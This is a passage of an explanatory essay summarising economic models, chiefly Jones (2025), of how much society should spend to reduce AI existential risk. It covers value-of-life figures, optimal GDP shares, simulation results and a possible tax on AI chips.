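These models all divide up the resources that AI companies already have. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, instead asks how much avoiding a catastrophe would be worth to society. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than US GDP per person of about $85,000.

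The amount worth spending also depends on how well the spending works. In the baseline case, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone, and the danger arrives once, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. This calculation counts only people alive today, and giving weight to one future generation of the same size raises the best spending level to 29.5 percent of GDP.

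Jones tests whether any spending is worthwhile by multiplying the value of the lives at stake in the removable risk by the effectiveness of spending over the decade. Spending is worthwhile only if the product exceeds 1. The value is 0.6 years of GDP in the baseline and the effectiveness is 5, so the product is 3. If spending were five times less effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best amount to spend would be zero.

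The answer therefore depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows well. Jones ran 10 million simulations, with risks between 0 and 2 percent and a wide range of values for the other inputs. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that even with a risk of about 1 percent, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of its consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe. That is the most society should pay to remove the risk completely, whereas Jones calculates the best amount to spend when spending removes only part of it.

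For a country of 340 million people, 1 percent of GDP at Jones's figure is about $290 billion a year, nearly six times what OpenAI plans to spend on compute in 2026. This is not a budget for the labs, because it covers anything that lowers the risk, including work by governments and universities. It also doesn't depend on the size of the AI industry. If the labs' compute triples, the amount worth spending changes only if the danger, the value of what is at stake or the effectiveness of the work changes too. A target based on Jones's method would behave much like a fixed sum, because GDP grows by only a few percent a year, but it would start far larger than any fixed sum an AI company has promised.

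Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. The largest cloud companies are on course to invest $770 billion in 2026, and the tax would have to take 38 percent of that to raise $290 billion. If the tax rate stayed constant, the revenue would grow with the companies' investment, whether or not the risk grew as fast.
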